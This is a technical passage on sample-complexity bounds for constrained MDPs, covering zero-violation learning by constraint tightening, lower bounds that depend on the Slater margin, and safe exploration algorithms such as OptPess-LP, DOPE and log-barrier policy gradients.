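Most of the guarantees in the previous section allow a small violation. When no violation is acceptable, the learner must return a policy whose true expected cost is at most b. This is hard because the learner can only estimate expected costs from samples. If the optimal policy lies on the constraint boundary and the learner solves its estimated problem as though the estimates were exact, the returned policy violates the true constraint whenever the learner has underestimated that policy's cost. This happens about half the time, and collecting more samples makes the violation smaller but barely less frequent.

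In this section, zero violation means that the returned policy satisfies the true constraint with high probability over the random samples. The usual way to achieve this is to tighten the constraint, which reduces the reward and requires more samples.

### How tightening works

Suppose the learner estimates every policy's expected cost and reward to within κ, and some policy π̄ has slack ξ. The learner solves the estimated problem with threshold b − κ. The solution π̂ has a true cost of at most b, because the estimate is off by at most κ.

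To bound the lost reward, we can again mix π̄ with π*, as in the section on the Lagrangian. With exact costs, following π̄ with probability κ/ξ would be enough to meet the lower threshold. But the learner may overestimate the mixture's cost by κ, so the true cost should be at most b − 2κ, and the probability has to be 2κ/ξ. The mixture earns

(2κ/ξ)(V_r(π*) − V_r(π̄))

less than π*. Errors in the estimated rewards can cost π̂ a further 2κ.

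If total rewards lie between 0 and 1, a loss of about ε therefore requires κ of order εξ. The average of n independent samples typically has an error of order 1/√n, so the learner needs about 1/(εξ)² samples. For ε = 0.1 and ξ = 0.05, κ is 0.005 and the number of samples is 40,000, up to constants. If violations of size ε were acceptable, the error could be as large as 0.1, which takes only 100 samples, again up to constants.

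In the two-action example with ξ = δ = 0.05, the best policy takes the risky action with probability p = 0.5. With κ = 0.005, a learner that underestimates both costs by 0.005 chooses p = 0.5, whose true cost is exactly b. If it overestimates both by 0.005, it chooses p = 0.4 and loses 0.1 of reward.

The comparison between 40,000 and 100 samples is a little unfair, though, because a tolerance of 0.1 would accept even always taking the risky action, which exceeds the threshold by only 0.05. A designer who tolerated violations of at most 0.005 would also need about 40,000 samples. Zero violation thus takes about as many samples as allowing a violation of size εξ.

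The factor 1/ξ is also a worst case, because the loss per unit of tightening is only λ*. In the earlier example with ξ = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, λ* is 19.6, while 1/ξ is 1,000. For ε = 0.005, the general formula 1/(εξ)² gives 40 billion samples, but a designer who knew λ* could set κ to ε/λ* and would need only about 15 million.

### An algorithm for learning with a simulator

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) bounds the number of samples needed for zero violation in discounted problems with one constraint. The learner samples from a simulator (a generative model), so safety during data collection is not an issue. It knows the rewards and costs of each state-action pair but not the transition probabilities.

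The algorithm has four steps:

1. Draw N next states for every state-action pair, and use their frequencies as estimated transition probabilities.
2. Add a tiny random amount to the reward of each pair, and replace the threshold b with an adjusted threshold b′.
3. Starting from λ = 0, repeatedly find the best policy for the priced reward r − λc in the estimated model. After each such policy, change λ by a step size times the policy's estimated cost minus b′, clip λ to an interval from 0 to U, and round it to the nearest point of a fine grid.
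4. Return a mixture of all the policies found in step 3, with equal weights.

Step 3 is dual descent, which oscillates between extreme policies, as the previous section showed. Here the oscillation occurs only during computation, and the learner returns the mixture.

The algorithm chooses its policies using the same samples that it uses to estimate their values, so it may favour policies that look better on the samples than they are. Standard error bounds don't account for this, because they apply only to a policy chosen in advance. A bound that holds for all policies at once would, but the known analysis then requires |S| times as many samples. The grid and the random rewards solve the problem without this increase. The grid limits the algorithm to finitely many values of λ, and the random rewards make the best action in each state clearly better than the others, so tiny changes in the data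 do not change the best policy. For each state-action pair, one can then list a small set of candidate policies without using that pair's samples, and show that the algorithm's policy is on the list.

### Why allowing a small violation removes the need for a margin

Vaswani and colleagues distinguish two goals, relaxed feasibility and strict feasibility. Both allow the returned policy to fall short of the optimal reward by up to ε. Relaxed feasibility also allows it to exceed the threshold by up to ε, while strict feasibility does not allow it to exceed the threshold. The same algorithm achieves both goals with different values of b′.

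For relaxed feasibility, the algorithm loosens the constraint to b′ = b + 3ε/8. This loosening, estimation errors of up to 3ε/8 and an optimisation error of ε/4 add up to a violation of at most ε. The optimal policy π* remains feasible in the estimated problem, so the constraint causes no loss of reward.

Loosening the constraint also creates an artificial margin. The true problem is feasible, so its lowest-cost policy has cost at most b, even if ξ = 0. In the loosened problem, this policy has slack of at least 3ε/8 minus the estimation error. If that error is at most ε/8, the slack is at least ε/4. The multiplier bound from the section on the Lagrangian then limits λ* in the estimated problem to order 1/((1 − γ)ε), and this limit sets the cap U. The designer therefore doesn't need to know ξ, and the theorem doesn't assume Slater's condition.

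The total number of samples is of order

SA/((1 − γ)³ε²),

where SA is the number of state-action pairs, up to logarithmic factors. This matches the known lower bound for ordinary Markov decision processes, so the constraint adds nothing to the order of the sample size. The best earlier bound for a method that estimates a model was larger by a factor of |S|.

The guarantee can still allow a policy that earns its reward by violating the constraint. In the example with ξ = 0, the safe action has cost b, the risky action has cost b + 0.05, and the only feasible policy has reward 0. With ε = 0.1, the loosened threshold is b + 0.0375, so the algorithm can return a policy that takes the risky action three-quarters of the time.

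### The price of strict feasibility

For strict feasibility, the algorithm lowers the threshold by κ, which is of order (1 − γ)εξ. (The theorem gives the constant as 1/20 and its proof as 1/40.) The factor 1 − γ appears because total rewards can now be as large as 1/(1 − γ), so each unit of tightening can cost up to 1/((1 − γ)ξ) of reward. With N samples per pair, the error in an estimated value is of order 1/√((1 − γ)³N). Setting this equal to κ and multiplying by the number of pairs gives

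SA/((1 − γ)⁵ε²ξ²).

The strict bound is 1/((1 − γ)ξ)² times the relaxed one, where (1 − γ)ξ is the margin as a fraction of the largest possible total cost. For γ = 0.9, the total cost can reach 10, so a margin of 1 is a tenth of the maximum and multiplies the number of samples by 100. A margin of 0.1 multiplies it by 10,000.

Computation grows even faster, because the algorithm has to find on the order of 1/((1 − γ)⁶ε²ξ⁴) policies in step 3, although it needs no new samples for them. One factor of 1/ξ comes from the range of λ and another from the smaller error that tightening allows, and the number of iterations grows as the square of their product. NPG-PD has the same dependence on ξ if we run it with exact values and threshold b − κ until its violation bound falls below κ.

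### Why no algorithm can avoid the factor 1/ξ²

Vaswani and colleagues show that, in the worst case, no algorithm can achieve zero violation with fewer samples, apart from logarithmic factors. They start from a problem with two actions, like the example above, in which a small error in one cost greatly changes the best policy.

To turn this into a limit on every algorithm, consider two problems that differ only in the safe action. In problem A it costs b − ξ, and in problem B it costs b − ξ + e for some small e. The risky action costs b + ξ in both. The best feasible p is 1/2 in A and

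(ξ − e)/(2ξ − e) ≈ 1/2 − e/(4ξ)

in B. A learner that cannot tell the problems apart has to keep p at the lower value, because otherwise it violates the constraint in B. It then loses about e/(4ξ) of reward in A. With ξ = 0.05, this loss reaches 0.1 when e is about 0.017. A learner that wants to lose less must detect differences of that size, which takes about 1/0.017², or roughly 3,500, samples. This is of the same order as the 40,000 in the tightening argument, with a smaller constant.

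The full proof hides such a difference among many state-action pairs. It uses a family of SA + 1 CMDPs. In each, a tree of routing states leads from the start to a large number of branches. At the end of a branch, the policy chooses between two options:

- A permanent state gives no reward and has expected cost ξ below the threshold.
- A rewarding state pays 1 per step until the process drops out of it, and its expected cost exceeds the threshold by an amount of order ξ.

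The action chosen in the rewarding state determines how likely the process is to stay there, and staying longer slightly reduces the excess cost. In the reference CMDP, one branch is best. In each of the other CMDPs, one action on a different branch is slightly better.

The better action changes the total reward from the rewarding state by only about (1 − γ)εξ, which would be negligible without the constraint. But its lower cost allows the policy to enter the rewarding state more often, which raises the best reward by about ε, so the learner has to find this action. Checking one candidate takes on the order of 1/((1 − γ)³e²) samples, where e = (1 − γ)εξ. Since any of the SA state-action pairs could be the better one, the total is of order SA/((1 − γ)⁵ε²ξ²), the same as the upper bound.

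This is a statement about the hardest problems with margin ξ, in which the unsafe option's excess is about as large as the margin.

### Estimating an unknown margin

The strict version of the algorithm uses the margin ξ to set the threshold, the cap and the number of samples. If ξ is unknown, Vaswani and colleagues estimate it first. The learner ignores the reward and estimates the lowest achievable expected cost. It starts with an error tolerance of 1/(1 − γ) and halves it each round until the estimated margin is at least nine times the tolerance. The estimate is then within 20 per cent of ξ, with high probability.

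The search needs on the order of SA/((1 − γ)³ξ²) samples in total. This is (1 − γ)²ε² times the strict bound, or one ten-thousandth of it for γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, so for small ε the search adds little to the total. The learner can divide the estimate by 1.2 to get a lower bound on ξ, since overestimating the margin is dangerous and underestimating it is only wasteful.

The stopping rule uses the absolute difference between the estimated lowest cost and b, so the search also stops if the problem is infeasible, and a user should check the sign of the difference. If ξ = 0, then with high probability the estimated margin stays below the stopping level in every round and the search never ends. The learner cannot tell this case from a positive margin that is still too small to detect.

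### The same split in other settings

The exponents in these bounds depend on how a paper scales values. Vaswani and colleagues compare their strict bound, of order SA/((1 − γ)⁵ε²ξ²), with an earlier one by Bai and co-authors (2021), whose primal-dual method also achieves zero violation by tightening. Bai and co-authors multiply all totals by 1 − γ so that they lie between 0 and 1, which makes their ε and ξ smaller by the same factor. Their bound is of order SA/((1 − γ)²ε²ξ²) in scaled units and SA/((1 − γ)⁶ε²ξ²) in unscaled units. For γ = 0.99, it is therefore 100 times worse than the bound of Vaswani and colleagues, although it looks a million times better before the conversion.

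Two later papers derive strict and relaxed bounds for other ways of totalling reward and cost. Wei, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, study long-run averages with a generative model. Without discounting, the difficulty depends on how long the effects of the starting state last, which they measure with two numbers. The transient time B is the longest expected time, over starting states and deterministic policies, before the process enters the set of states that it keeps revisiting. The bias span M bounds how much the starting state can change the total reward or cost, apart from differences in the long-run average. The relaxed bound is of order SA(B + M)/ε², and the strict bound is of order SA(B + M)/(ε²ξ²).

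Their method replaces the average with a discounted total and applies the algorithm above. For relaxed feasibility, 1/(1 − γ) is of order (B + M)/ε, and strict feasibility adds a factor of 1/ξ. The discounted total only approximates the average, and under strict feasibility the approximation error must also be smaller than κ. The algorithm returns a mixture of deterministic policies, and the benchmark is the best such mixture. This is sensible because Kallenberg's example in the first section has no optimal stationary policy.

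Wei and colleagues assume that the learner knows B, M and a positive lower bound on the margin. Their upper bounds also require a limit on the accumulated variance of the discounted values under every policy. The lower bound SAM/(ε²ξ²) holds even for adaptive algorithms, which decide where to sample as they go. The corresponding bound with B holds only for algorithms that sample every state-action pair equally often, so an adaptive algorithm might need fewer samples than this bound on problems with long transients.

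In the online setting, the learner has no simulator and must reach a state before it can sample from it. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) shows that, with H steps per episode, about SAH³/ε² episodes are enough for relaxed feasibility and about SAH⁵/(ε²ξ²) for strict feasibility. The paper derives the relaxed bound from a regret bound, using the mixture of all the policies played. A lower bound for generative models also applies online, because a learner with a simulator can use it to generate episodes and run any online algorithm on them.

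Rescaling all totals to [0, 1] makes the pattern easier to see. In the bounds, this replaces ε and ξ by ε/(1 − γ) and ξ/(1 − γ) for discounted problems, and by Hε and Hξ for episodic ones.

| Setting | Violation up to ε | Zero violation |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted, simulator | SA/((1 − γ)ε²) | SA/((1 − γ)ε²ξ²) |
| Long-run average, simulator | SA(B + M)/ε² | SA(B + M)/(ε²ξ²) |
| Episodes of H steps, online | SAH/ε² | SAH/(ε²ξ²) |

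In every row, each bound is proportional to a measure of how long decisions have effects, and requiring zero violation multiplies the bound by 1/ξ². The bounds in the last row are in episodes rather than single transitions, which the other rows use.

*Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (2025) sets the same two goals for problems whose states and actions have known features, and again measures difficulty by the Slater margin.

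### Zero violation from a fixed dataset

Sometimes a learner cannot collect its own samples and has to use data that someone else collected. Chen and colleagues treat this case in their paper on off-policy learning. The dataset contains N independent transitions, with state-action pairs drawn from a distribution μ. If the optimal policy relies on pairs that are rare in the data, the learner needs many more transitions.

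The concentrability coefficient C* measures this mismatch. It is roughly the largest ratio of the share of discounted time that an optimal policy spends on a pair to that pair's share of the data. If the optimal policy spends 10 per cent of its discounted time on a pair that makes up 1 per cent of the data, C* is at least 10.

The algorithm, deviation-controlled primal-dual learning (DPDL), works with occupancy measures instead of policies. It assigns a multiplier to each flow equation and each cost constraint. A single record then gives an unbiased estimate of the direction in which to change the occupancy measure and all the multipliers. DPDL searches only among occupancy measures that stay within a fixed ratio of the data distribution, because rare state-action pairs would otherwise make the estimates erratic. At the end, it averages the occupancy measures and computes the action probabilities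 from the average. This gives one stationary policy, so the user doesn't have to store a mixture.

DPDL reaches zero violation by tightening every constraint by κ = 5φε, where φ/(1 − γ) is the slack that the learner knows some policy to have. This costs reward of order ε. The number of records is of order

min(|S||A|, |S| + I) C*/((1 − γ)⁴φ²ε²),

where I is the number of constraints. The term |S| + I appears because some optimal policy uses at most that many state-action pairs.

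The headline version of this bound omits φ. If φ describes the true margin, so that φ = (1 − γ)ξ, the bound is proportional to 1/((1 − γ)⁶ε²ξ²). The paper proves a lower bound with the same dependence on C* and on the number of states, actions and constraints. But the lower bound does not contain the margin, so it does not establish that the upper bound's dependence on φ is optimal for fixed datasets.

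The guarantee of zero violation also depends on the permitted ratio. If the ratio is smaller than C*, the search excludes the optimal policies, and the returned policy may violate the constraints. An adaptive version of DPDL therefore doubles the ratio until a separate check accepts the policy as safe in two consecutive rounds and the reward has stopped improving.

### Why a guarantee of zero violation needs a margin

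The strict bounds grow without limit as ξ approaches 0. This suggests that zero violation is impossible at ξ = 0, but an upper bound cannot prove it, and the lower bound above concerns positive margins. Chen and colleagues address the case ξ = 0 directly. Their theorem states that for every algorithm and every number of records N, there is a CMDP with one constraint in which the expected violation of the returned policy is at least of order

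√(SC/((1 − γ)³N)),

or 1/(1 − γ) if that is smaller. Here S limits the number of states and C limits the concentrability coefficient.

The hard CMDP has many decision states, which the process visits equally often, and two actions in each. In terms of costs, the correct action leads with equal probability to a state with cost 1 or a state with cost −1. The wrong action leads to the state with cost 1 with probability (1 + d)/2, for some small d. The correct action varies from state to state, and the learner has to identify it from the data. The threshold is 0, and there are no rewards.

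The expected cost of a policy is proportional to d times its average probability of choosing the wrong action. The lowest possible cost is therefore 0, and only the policy that is correct in every state achieves it. Since the threshold is also 0, the Slater margin is 0. A learner also gains nothing by giving up reward, because there is none.

The proof chooses d after fixing the algorithm and N. It makes d proportional to 1/√N, so small that N records are too few to identify all the correct actions. The theorem therefore shows that no sample size fixed in advance is enough for every problem of this kind with ξ = 0. It does not provide one CMDP on which every algorithm fails for every N, because if d is fixed and N grows, a learner eventually identifies the correct actions with high probability.

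Two problems, each with a single decision, show why. Let b = 1/2, and suppose that each sampled cost is either 0 or 1. In problem 1, the left action has expected cost 1/2 and the right action 1/2 + e. In problem 2, these costs are swapped. Each problem has exactly one feasible policy, and both have margin zero.

Suppose the learner returns a policy that chooses right with probability q. The violation is qe in problem 1 and (1 − q)e in problem 2. If the data looked the same in both problems, the average q would be the same. The two expected violations would then add up to e, so at least one would be e/2 or more.

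The data differ slightly between the two problems. With N samples in total and e = 1/(2√N), a standard inequality shows that the average q can differ by at most about 1/2. The two expected violations therefore add up to at least about e/2, so one is at least about e/4 = 1/(8√N). For N = 10,000, e is 0.005, and the learner has an expected violation of at least about 0.00125 in one of the problems. A million samples reduce this only to 0.000125. The same argument works if the learner chooses which action to sample next.

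The result is consistent with the relaxed bounds, which need no margin, because the unavoidable violation falls as 1/√N. At ξ = 0, a learner can make the violation arbitrarily small with enough samples, but it cannot guarantee zero violation.

Adding an action with expected cost 0.45 to both problems gives a margin of 0.05. The learner can identify this action with a number of samples of order 1/0.05² = 400, but even with 10,000 samples it cannot reliably tell whether left or right is feasible. If it takes the new action with probability 0.1, the expected cost falls by 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, while choosing wrongly between left and right the rest of the time adds at most 0.9 × 0.005 = 0.0045. This mixing, which also bounded the lost reward at the start of this section, therefore makes the policy feasible in both problems.

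Chen and colleagues describe Slater's condition as necessary for zero violation, which is true of algorithms that start without knowing any feasible policy. If the designer already knows one, for example because standing still is certain to satisfy the constraint, the learner can return that policy and achieve zero violation even when ξ = 0, though it may have to give up most of the reward.

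## Exploring without violating the constraint

A learner that only has to return a feasible policy can violate the constraint while it collects data, but a robot that learns among people may have to satisfy it throughout. In this section, zero violation means that, with high probability over the data, every policy the learner plays, from the first episode on, has a true expected cost of at most b. The strong violation is then also zero. Slater's condition is no longer enough, because the learner has to act before it has any data.

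### Why the learner has to know a safe policy

Suppose that one of two actions, left and right, costs b − ξ and the other costs b + δ, and the learner doesn't know which is which. Slater's condition holds either way, with margin ξ. In the first episode, the learner goes left with some probability q. This policy is feasible when q ≤ ξ/(ξ + δ) if right is the safe action, and when 1 − q ≤ ξ/(ξ + δ) if left is. Both inequalities can hold only if ξ ≥ δ. With ξ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, every first policy violates the constraint in at least one of the two cases.

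If ξ ≥ δ, tossing a fair coin is feasible in both cases. The learner then knows a safe policy without knowing which action is safe. In general, it needs a policy that is feasible in every problem it considers possible.

The known policy also needs slack, or the learner can never try anything else. Suppose each episode has H steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and the known policy π⁰ has expected cost at most c⁰ < b. Any other policy costs at most H, so a mixture that plays that policy with probability (b − c⁰)/(H − c⁰) and π⁰ otherwise is feasible from the first episode. If c⁰ = b, this probability is zero.

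Researchers who study bandits, which are decision problems with a single state, make the same kind of assumption. *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (2019) defines safety as a minimum expected reward in each round, and assumes the learner is given a baseline action whose expected reward has a known lower bound above that minimum.

### OptPess-LP

*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives an algorithm for finite CMDPs with unknown transitions, rewards and costs. The algorithm takes as input a strictly feasible policy π⁰ and its expected cost c⁰. The slack of this policy, G = b − c⁰, is at most the Slater margin ξ, and can be much smaller if π⁰ is not the safest policy available.

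The algorithm, OptPess-LP, is optimistic about rewards and pessimistic about costs. If the learner has tried action a in state s at a given step N times, its estimates have a confidence radius

β = √(Z/N),

where Z grows only logarithmically with the number of episodes K. Before each episode, the algorithm does the following:

1. It estimates the transition probabilities, rewards and costs from all earlier episodes.
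2. It adds (1 + |S|H)(1 + 4H/G)β to each estimated reward.
3. It adds (1 + |S|H)β to each estimated cost.
4. It computes the cost of π⁰ in this pessimistic model. If the result is at least (b + c⁰)/2, it plays π⁰.
5. Otherwise, it solves a linear program for the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those with pessimistic cost at most b, and plays that policy.

At first the confidence radii are so large that every policy may look infeasible, including π⁰. The algorithm therefore runs π⁰, which gradually reduces the uncertainty about the states and actions that π⁰ uses. The test in step 4 requires π⁰ to have slack of more than G/2 in the pessimistic model. This is stricter than necessary, but it guarantees that the set of policies in step 5 is not empty and leaves room for policies other than π⁰.

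### Why no episode violates the constraint

The proof assumes that every estimated cost and transition probability is within its radius β of its true value, which holds with high probability in all K episodes at once. The algorithm adds (1 + |S|H)β to each estimated cost, and the estimate is at most β too low, so the pessimistic cost of each state-action pair exceeds its true cost by at least |S|Hβ.

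Errors in the transition probabilities can hide some future cost. There are |S| possible next states, each probability is off by at most β, and the cost of the remaining steps is at most H. The estimated model can therefore understate the expected future cost by at most |S|Hβ at each step, which the surplus from the previous paragraph covers. Adding up the steps gives, for every policy π,

pessimistic cost of π ≥ V_c(π).

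Any policy that passes the test in step 5 therefore has a true cost of at most b. In the remaining episodes the algorithm plays π⁰, which is feasible by assumption. Since the inequality holds for all policies at once, it doesn't matter that the algorithm chose its policy using the same data. The proof also works if c⁰ is only an upper bound on the cost of π⁰.

If the designer knows π⁰ but has no bound on its cost, the learner can first play π⁰ until the estimated slack is at least three times the estimation error. Liu and colleagues show that this takes on the order of 1/G² episodes, up to logarithmic factors, and yields a cost bound that leaves at least half the true slack. The order of the regret stays the same.

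### What a small gap costs

With high probability, the regret of OptPess-LP is at most of order

(H³/G) √(|S|³|A|K),

plus a term that hardly grows with K. The earlier algorithms of Efroni and co-authors have regret of order H²√(|S|³|A|K) but also violate the constraint by a total of that order. Removing the violation thus multiplies the regret bound by H/G.

The proof uses the gap G twice. It first uses G to bound the fallback phase, which lasts at most on the order of H⁴|S|³|A|/G² episodes for G ≤ 1. It then uses G in the large reward bonus in step 2. The bonus is needed because the optimal policy π* may look infeasible in the pessimistic model, so the usual argument for optimism, that the chosen policy looks at least as good as π*, can fail.

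A larger bonus repairs the argument. Suppose the pessimistic model overstates the cost of π* by D. A mixture that plays π* with probability G/(G + 2D) and π⁰ otherwise still passes the test, because π⁰ has slack of at least G/2. This mixture can earn up to about 2DH/G less reward than π*. To make up for this loss, the bonus must be about 2H/G times as large as the uncertainty about cost. This inflates both the apparent value of rarely tried actions and the regret by a factor of order 1/G.

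### How long the two-action learner plays safe

In the two-action example, let b = 0.5 and ξ = δ, so that the best policy takes the risky action with probability p = 0.5. Suppose the learner knows the safe action and its cost, plans for a million episodes and accepts a 1 per cent chance of failure, which makes Z about 22. If the estimates are close to the truth, OptPess-LP plays only the safe action until 2√(Z/N) falls below ξ/2, which takes 16Z/ξ² episodes, or about 350/ξ².

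Much of this waiting is unnecessary in such a simple problem, because the learner already knows the safe action's cost. A learner that uses this knowledge directly could add √(Z/N) to the estimated cost of the risky action, cap the result at 1, and choose the largest p feasible at this inflated cost. The table compares the two learners, assuming the second also knows both rewards.

| ξ = δ | Safe episodes under OptPess-LP | First p when mixing directly | Episodes until p = 0.25 when mixing directly |
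|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 35,000 | 0.17 | 2,700 |
| 0.05 | 140,000 | 0.09 | 12,000 |
| 0.02 | 880,000 | 0.04 | 80,000 |
| 0.01 | 3,500,000 | 0.02 | 320,000 |

In the last row, OptPess-LP would need more than the planned million episodes, so it would never try the risky action. Both waiting times grow as 1/ξ². With a smaller margin, the learner can't try the risky action as often and has to know the action's cost more precisely.

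If the inflated cost is w above the true cost, the direct learner uses p = ξ/(ξ + δ + w) instead of ξ/(ξ + δ). Dividing the lost reward by p gives a loss of w/(ξ + δ) = λ*w for each trial of the risky action. The total loss after N trials is about 2λ*√(ZN). As with tightening, the loss is proportional to λ*, which is at most 1/ξ.

### Bandits and lower bounds

The algorithms in *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* (Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues, 2020) mix directly. The learner knows one safe action and its cost c⁰, and the expected cost of its policy must be at most b in every round. Over T rounds, the regret is of order √(nT)/(b − c⁰) with n actions, and d√T/(b − c⁰) when actions are described by d features. The safe action always passes the algorithms' test, so they need no fallback phase if c⁰ is known. If c⁰ is unknown, the learner first plays the safe action to estimate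 b − c⁰.

Pacchiano and colleagues limit the policy's expected cost, so an individual action may exceed the limit. Some earlier work on bandits requires each action taken to be safe. In the two-action example, that rule would forbid the risky action and reduce the best reward from 0.5 to 0.

They also prove a lower bound for their setting. In the two-action example, a variant of the two-problem argument from the previous section shows why a small margin must slow any safe learner. The risky action costs b + ξ in problem A and b + ξ + e in problem B, and the learner knows everything except which problem it faces. The largest feasible p is 1/2 in A and ξ/(2ξ + e) in B.

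Let e = 1/(2√T). Even T trials of the risky action are then too few to tell the problems apart reliably. A learner that is almost certain never to violate the constraint in B must keep p at or below ξ/(2ξ + e) in every episode, and it does the same in A with probability of about 1/2 or more. For large T, it then loses about e/(4ξ) per episode in A, or √T/(8ξ) in total.

When T = 1/(4ξ²), e equals ξ, so the learner is limited to p ≤ 1/3 for the whole run and loses at least 1/6 of reward in every episode. This initial period lasts 100 episodes for ξ = 0.05 and 2,500 for ξ = 0.01. The waiting times in the table are over a hundred times longer, but they also scale as 1/ξ².

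Other lower bounds concern finding the best safe action. *Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints* (2021) proves a lower bound on the number of samples this takes, with two terms for each coordinate of the decision. One is the usual number of samples needed to show that the coordinate is suboptimal, and the other is the number needed to learn its safety threshold. The bound holds even for a learner that may use any safe action from the start without first verifying that the action is safe.

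A real safe learner also has to explore in a suitable order, because it may have to show that one action is safe before it can try another. *Active Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) argues that standard proof techniques do not account for this difficulty, because they measure only how hard it is to verify the answer once it is known.

For finite CMDPs, we can compare how many episodes it takes to find a good feasible policy with and without safety during learning. If every policy played is feasible, so is the mixture of all of them, and its reward shortfall is the regret divided by K. For small ε, OptPess-LP therefore yields a feasible policy within ε of the optimum after about H⁶|S|³|A|/(ε²G²) episodes. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* allows violations during learning and gives a bound of about H⁵|S||A|/(ε²ξ²). If π⁰ is about as safe as possible, so that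 G is close to ξ, the two bounds depend on ε and the margin in the same way. They differ by a factor of |S|²H, and no known lower bound shows that safe exploration requires this many more episodes.

### DOPE: optimism about the transitions too

*DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) reduces this difference. Its algorithm, Doubly Optimistic and Pessimistic Exploration, also needs a known safe policy with known cost c⁰ < b. Like OptPess-LP, it adds bonuses to rewards and penalties to costs, but it also chooses the most favourable transition probabilities consistent with the data.

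Favourable transition probabilities could make an unsafe policy look safe. The algorithm prevents this by making the cost penalty at least as large as the error those probabilities can cause. A policy that satisfies the penalised constraint in the chosen model then also satisfies the true constraint in the real model.

Bura and colleagues' algorithm has regret of order (H³/G)|S|√(|A|K), which is better than OptPess-LP's by a factor of √|S|, and its fallback phase is shorter by a factor of |S|. They credit the second kind of optimism, but the smaller penalty can account for the better bounds. The penalty is smaller because their confidence ranges are narrower for next states that are nearly impossible or nearly certain. Summed over all next states, the error is of order √(|S|/N), compared with |S|/√N in OptPess-LP.

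In one of the small test problems, a device plays media from a buffer of up to 20 packets and requests either fast or slow delivery. The aim is to avoid an empty buffer while using fast delivery in at most half of the ten steps on average. DOPE and OptPess-LP both started from the optimal policy for a stricter threshold of 0.2b, and neither violated the constraint. OptPess-LP explored so little that its regret was still growing linearly when DOPE's had begun to level off. An optimistic algorithm without the safety requirement learned fastest but violated the constraint substantially.

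DOPE's regret was somewhat lower when it started from a less conservative safe policy. Such a policy has less slack, which makes the factor 1/G larger and by itself would imply higher regret. But a policy that uses more of the allowed cost can also earn more reward during the fallback phase, an effect not included in the worst-case bound.

*Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) extends safe exploration to linear CMDPs. Its algorithm guarantees that no episode violates the constraint and that regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The learner has to play the safe policy only a logarithmic number of times.

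### Keeping policies in the interior with a log barrier

The methods so far build a model of the transitions, which is impractical when the state space is very large. Ni and Kamgarpour (2023), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, instead adjust the parameters θ of a policy by gradient steps, using only sampled trajectories. They study discounted problems with m constraints and maximise

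V_r(π_θ) + η Σ_i log(b_i − V_c,i(π_θ)),

where η > 0 is a small weight. The log barrier pushes policies away from the boundary. The gradient of this objective is the reward gradient minus η/(b_i − V_c,i) times each cost gradient. The factor η/(b_i − V_c,i) acts as a multiplier that rises automatically when the slack shrinks.

In the two-action example with ξ = δ = 0.05, the barrier objective is largest at p = 0.5 − η. For η = 0.1, the policy has p = 0.4 and slack 0.01, and the implied multiplier is 0.1/0.01 = 10, which equals λ*. As η decreases, the policy approaches the optimum on the boundary from inside the feasible set, and its reward is η below the optimal reward.

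The learner must start from a known policy that satisfies every constraint with slack of at least ν > 0. Ni and Kamgarpour call this assumption Slater's condition, although the usual condition requires only that such a policy exists.

A barrier alone doesn't guarantee safety, because one long step can jump across it. The algorithm therefore computes a lower confidence bound s on the slack and an upper confidence bound q on how fast the slack changes in the direction of the step. It limits the length of each step to

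s / (√(Ms) + 2q),

where M bounds the curvature of the expected costs. Over a distance x, the slack can fall by at most about qx + Mx²/2. Substituting the maximum step length shows that a step uses up at most half of the slack. A second limit shortens the steps further where the barrier is steep. Near the boundary, the permitted step length is therefore roughly proportional to the slack.

Repeatedly halving the slack would still bring the policy arbitrarily close to the boundary, and the number of trajectories needed for an accurate gradient grows as 1/slack⁴. To prevent the policy from getting that close, Ni and Kamgarpour assume an extended Mangasarian–Fromovitz constraint qualification. It requires that at every feasible θ, a single direction increases the slack of all nearly active constraints at a rate above some fixed ℓ > 0. Slater's condition requires only that at least one strictly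 feasible policy exists.

With it, the slack stays above a constant times η throughout the run, but one of the paper's examples shows that the slack can otherwise become as small as order e^(−1/η).

The rate ℓ can depend on the Slater margin ξ, even when a bound mentions only ℓ. In the two-action example, if a softmax parameter sets p, the slack at the boundary changes with that parameter at a rate of ξδ/(ξ + δ), which goes to zero as ξ does. With one constraint, the bound on the number of samples grows as 1/ℓ⁶.

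To come within ε of the optimum, the method needs on the order of 1/ε² updates with about 1/ε⁴ trajectories each, or 1/ε⁶ trajectories in total. The final policy is then nearly optimal if the policy class is rich enough and its policies keep exploring. Softmax policies violate the exploration assumption as they become deterministic, so their parameters must stay bounded.

The primal-dual method of Bai and co-authors needs about 1/ε⁴ samples to achieve zero violation on average over the run. Ni and Kamgarpour attribute the additional factor of 1/ε² to safe exploration, but leave open whether it is unavoidable. OptPess-LP and DOPE avoid it in finite problems, where they need only on the order of 1/ε² episodes for small ε.

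In experiments on a small grid world, two competing methods also stayed feasible, but only after manual tuning of the step size. The adaptive rule made this tuning unnecessary.

### Learning without a known safe policy

Liu and colleagues also give an algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, for the case in which the learner knows no safe policy. It still requires as input a number c⁰ < b such that some policy has expected cost c⁰, which gives a known positive lower bound, b − c⁰, on the Slater margin.

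The algorithm is optimistic about both rewards and costs, but guards against violations by tightening the threshold in episode k by ε_k, which shrinks roughly as 1/√k. Otherwise it is a form of dual descent. It uses dynamic programming to find the policy that maximizes the reward minus the multiplier times the cost, which takes less computation than solving a linear program. In early episodes, the tightened problem may have no solution, but the algorithm can continue because this unconstrained maximization always has one. The multiplier rises in the meantime.

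The regret has the same leading order as OptPess-LP's. The total tightening, the estimation errors and the final multiplier all grow roughly as √K, but the total tightening is larger than the other two combined, so the violation stays below a constant that doesn't depend on K.

This constant bounds only the weak violation. The algorithm generally plays deterministic policies, so in the two-action example it has to switch between the safe and the risky action, as exact dual descent does. Its strong violation therefore grows without limit. Liu and colleagues' theorem does not rule out later violations, although they write that the algorithm violates constraints "during initial episodes".

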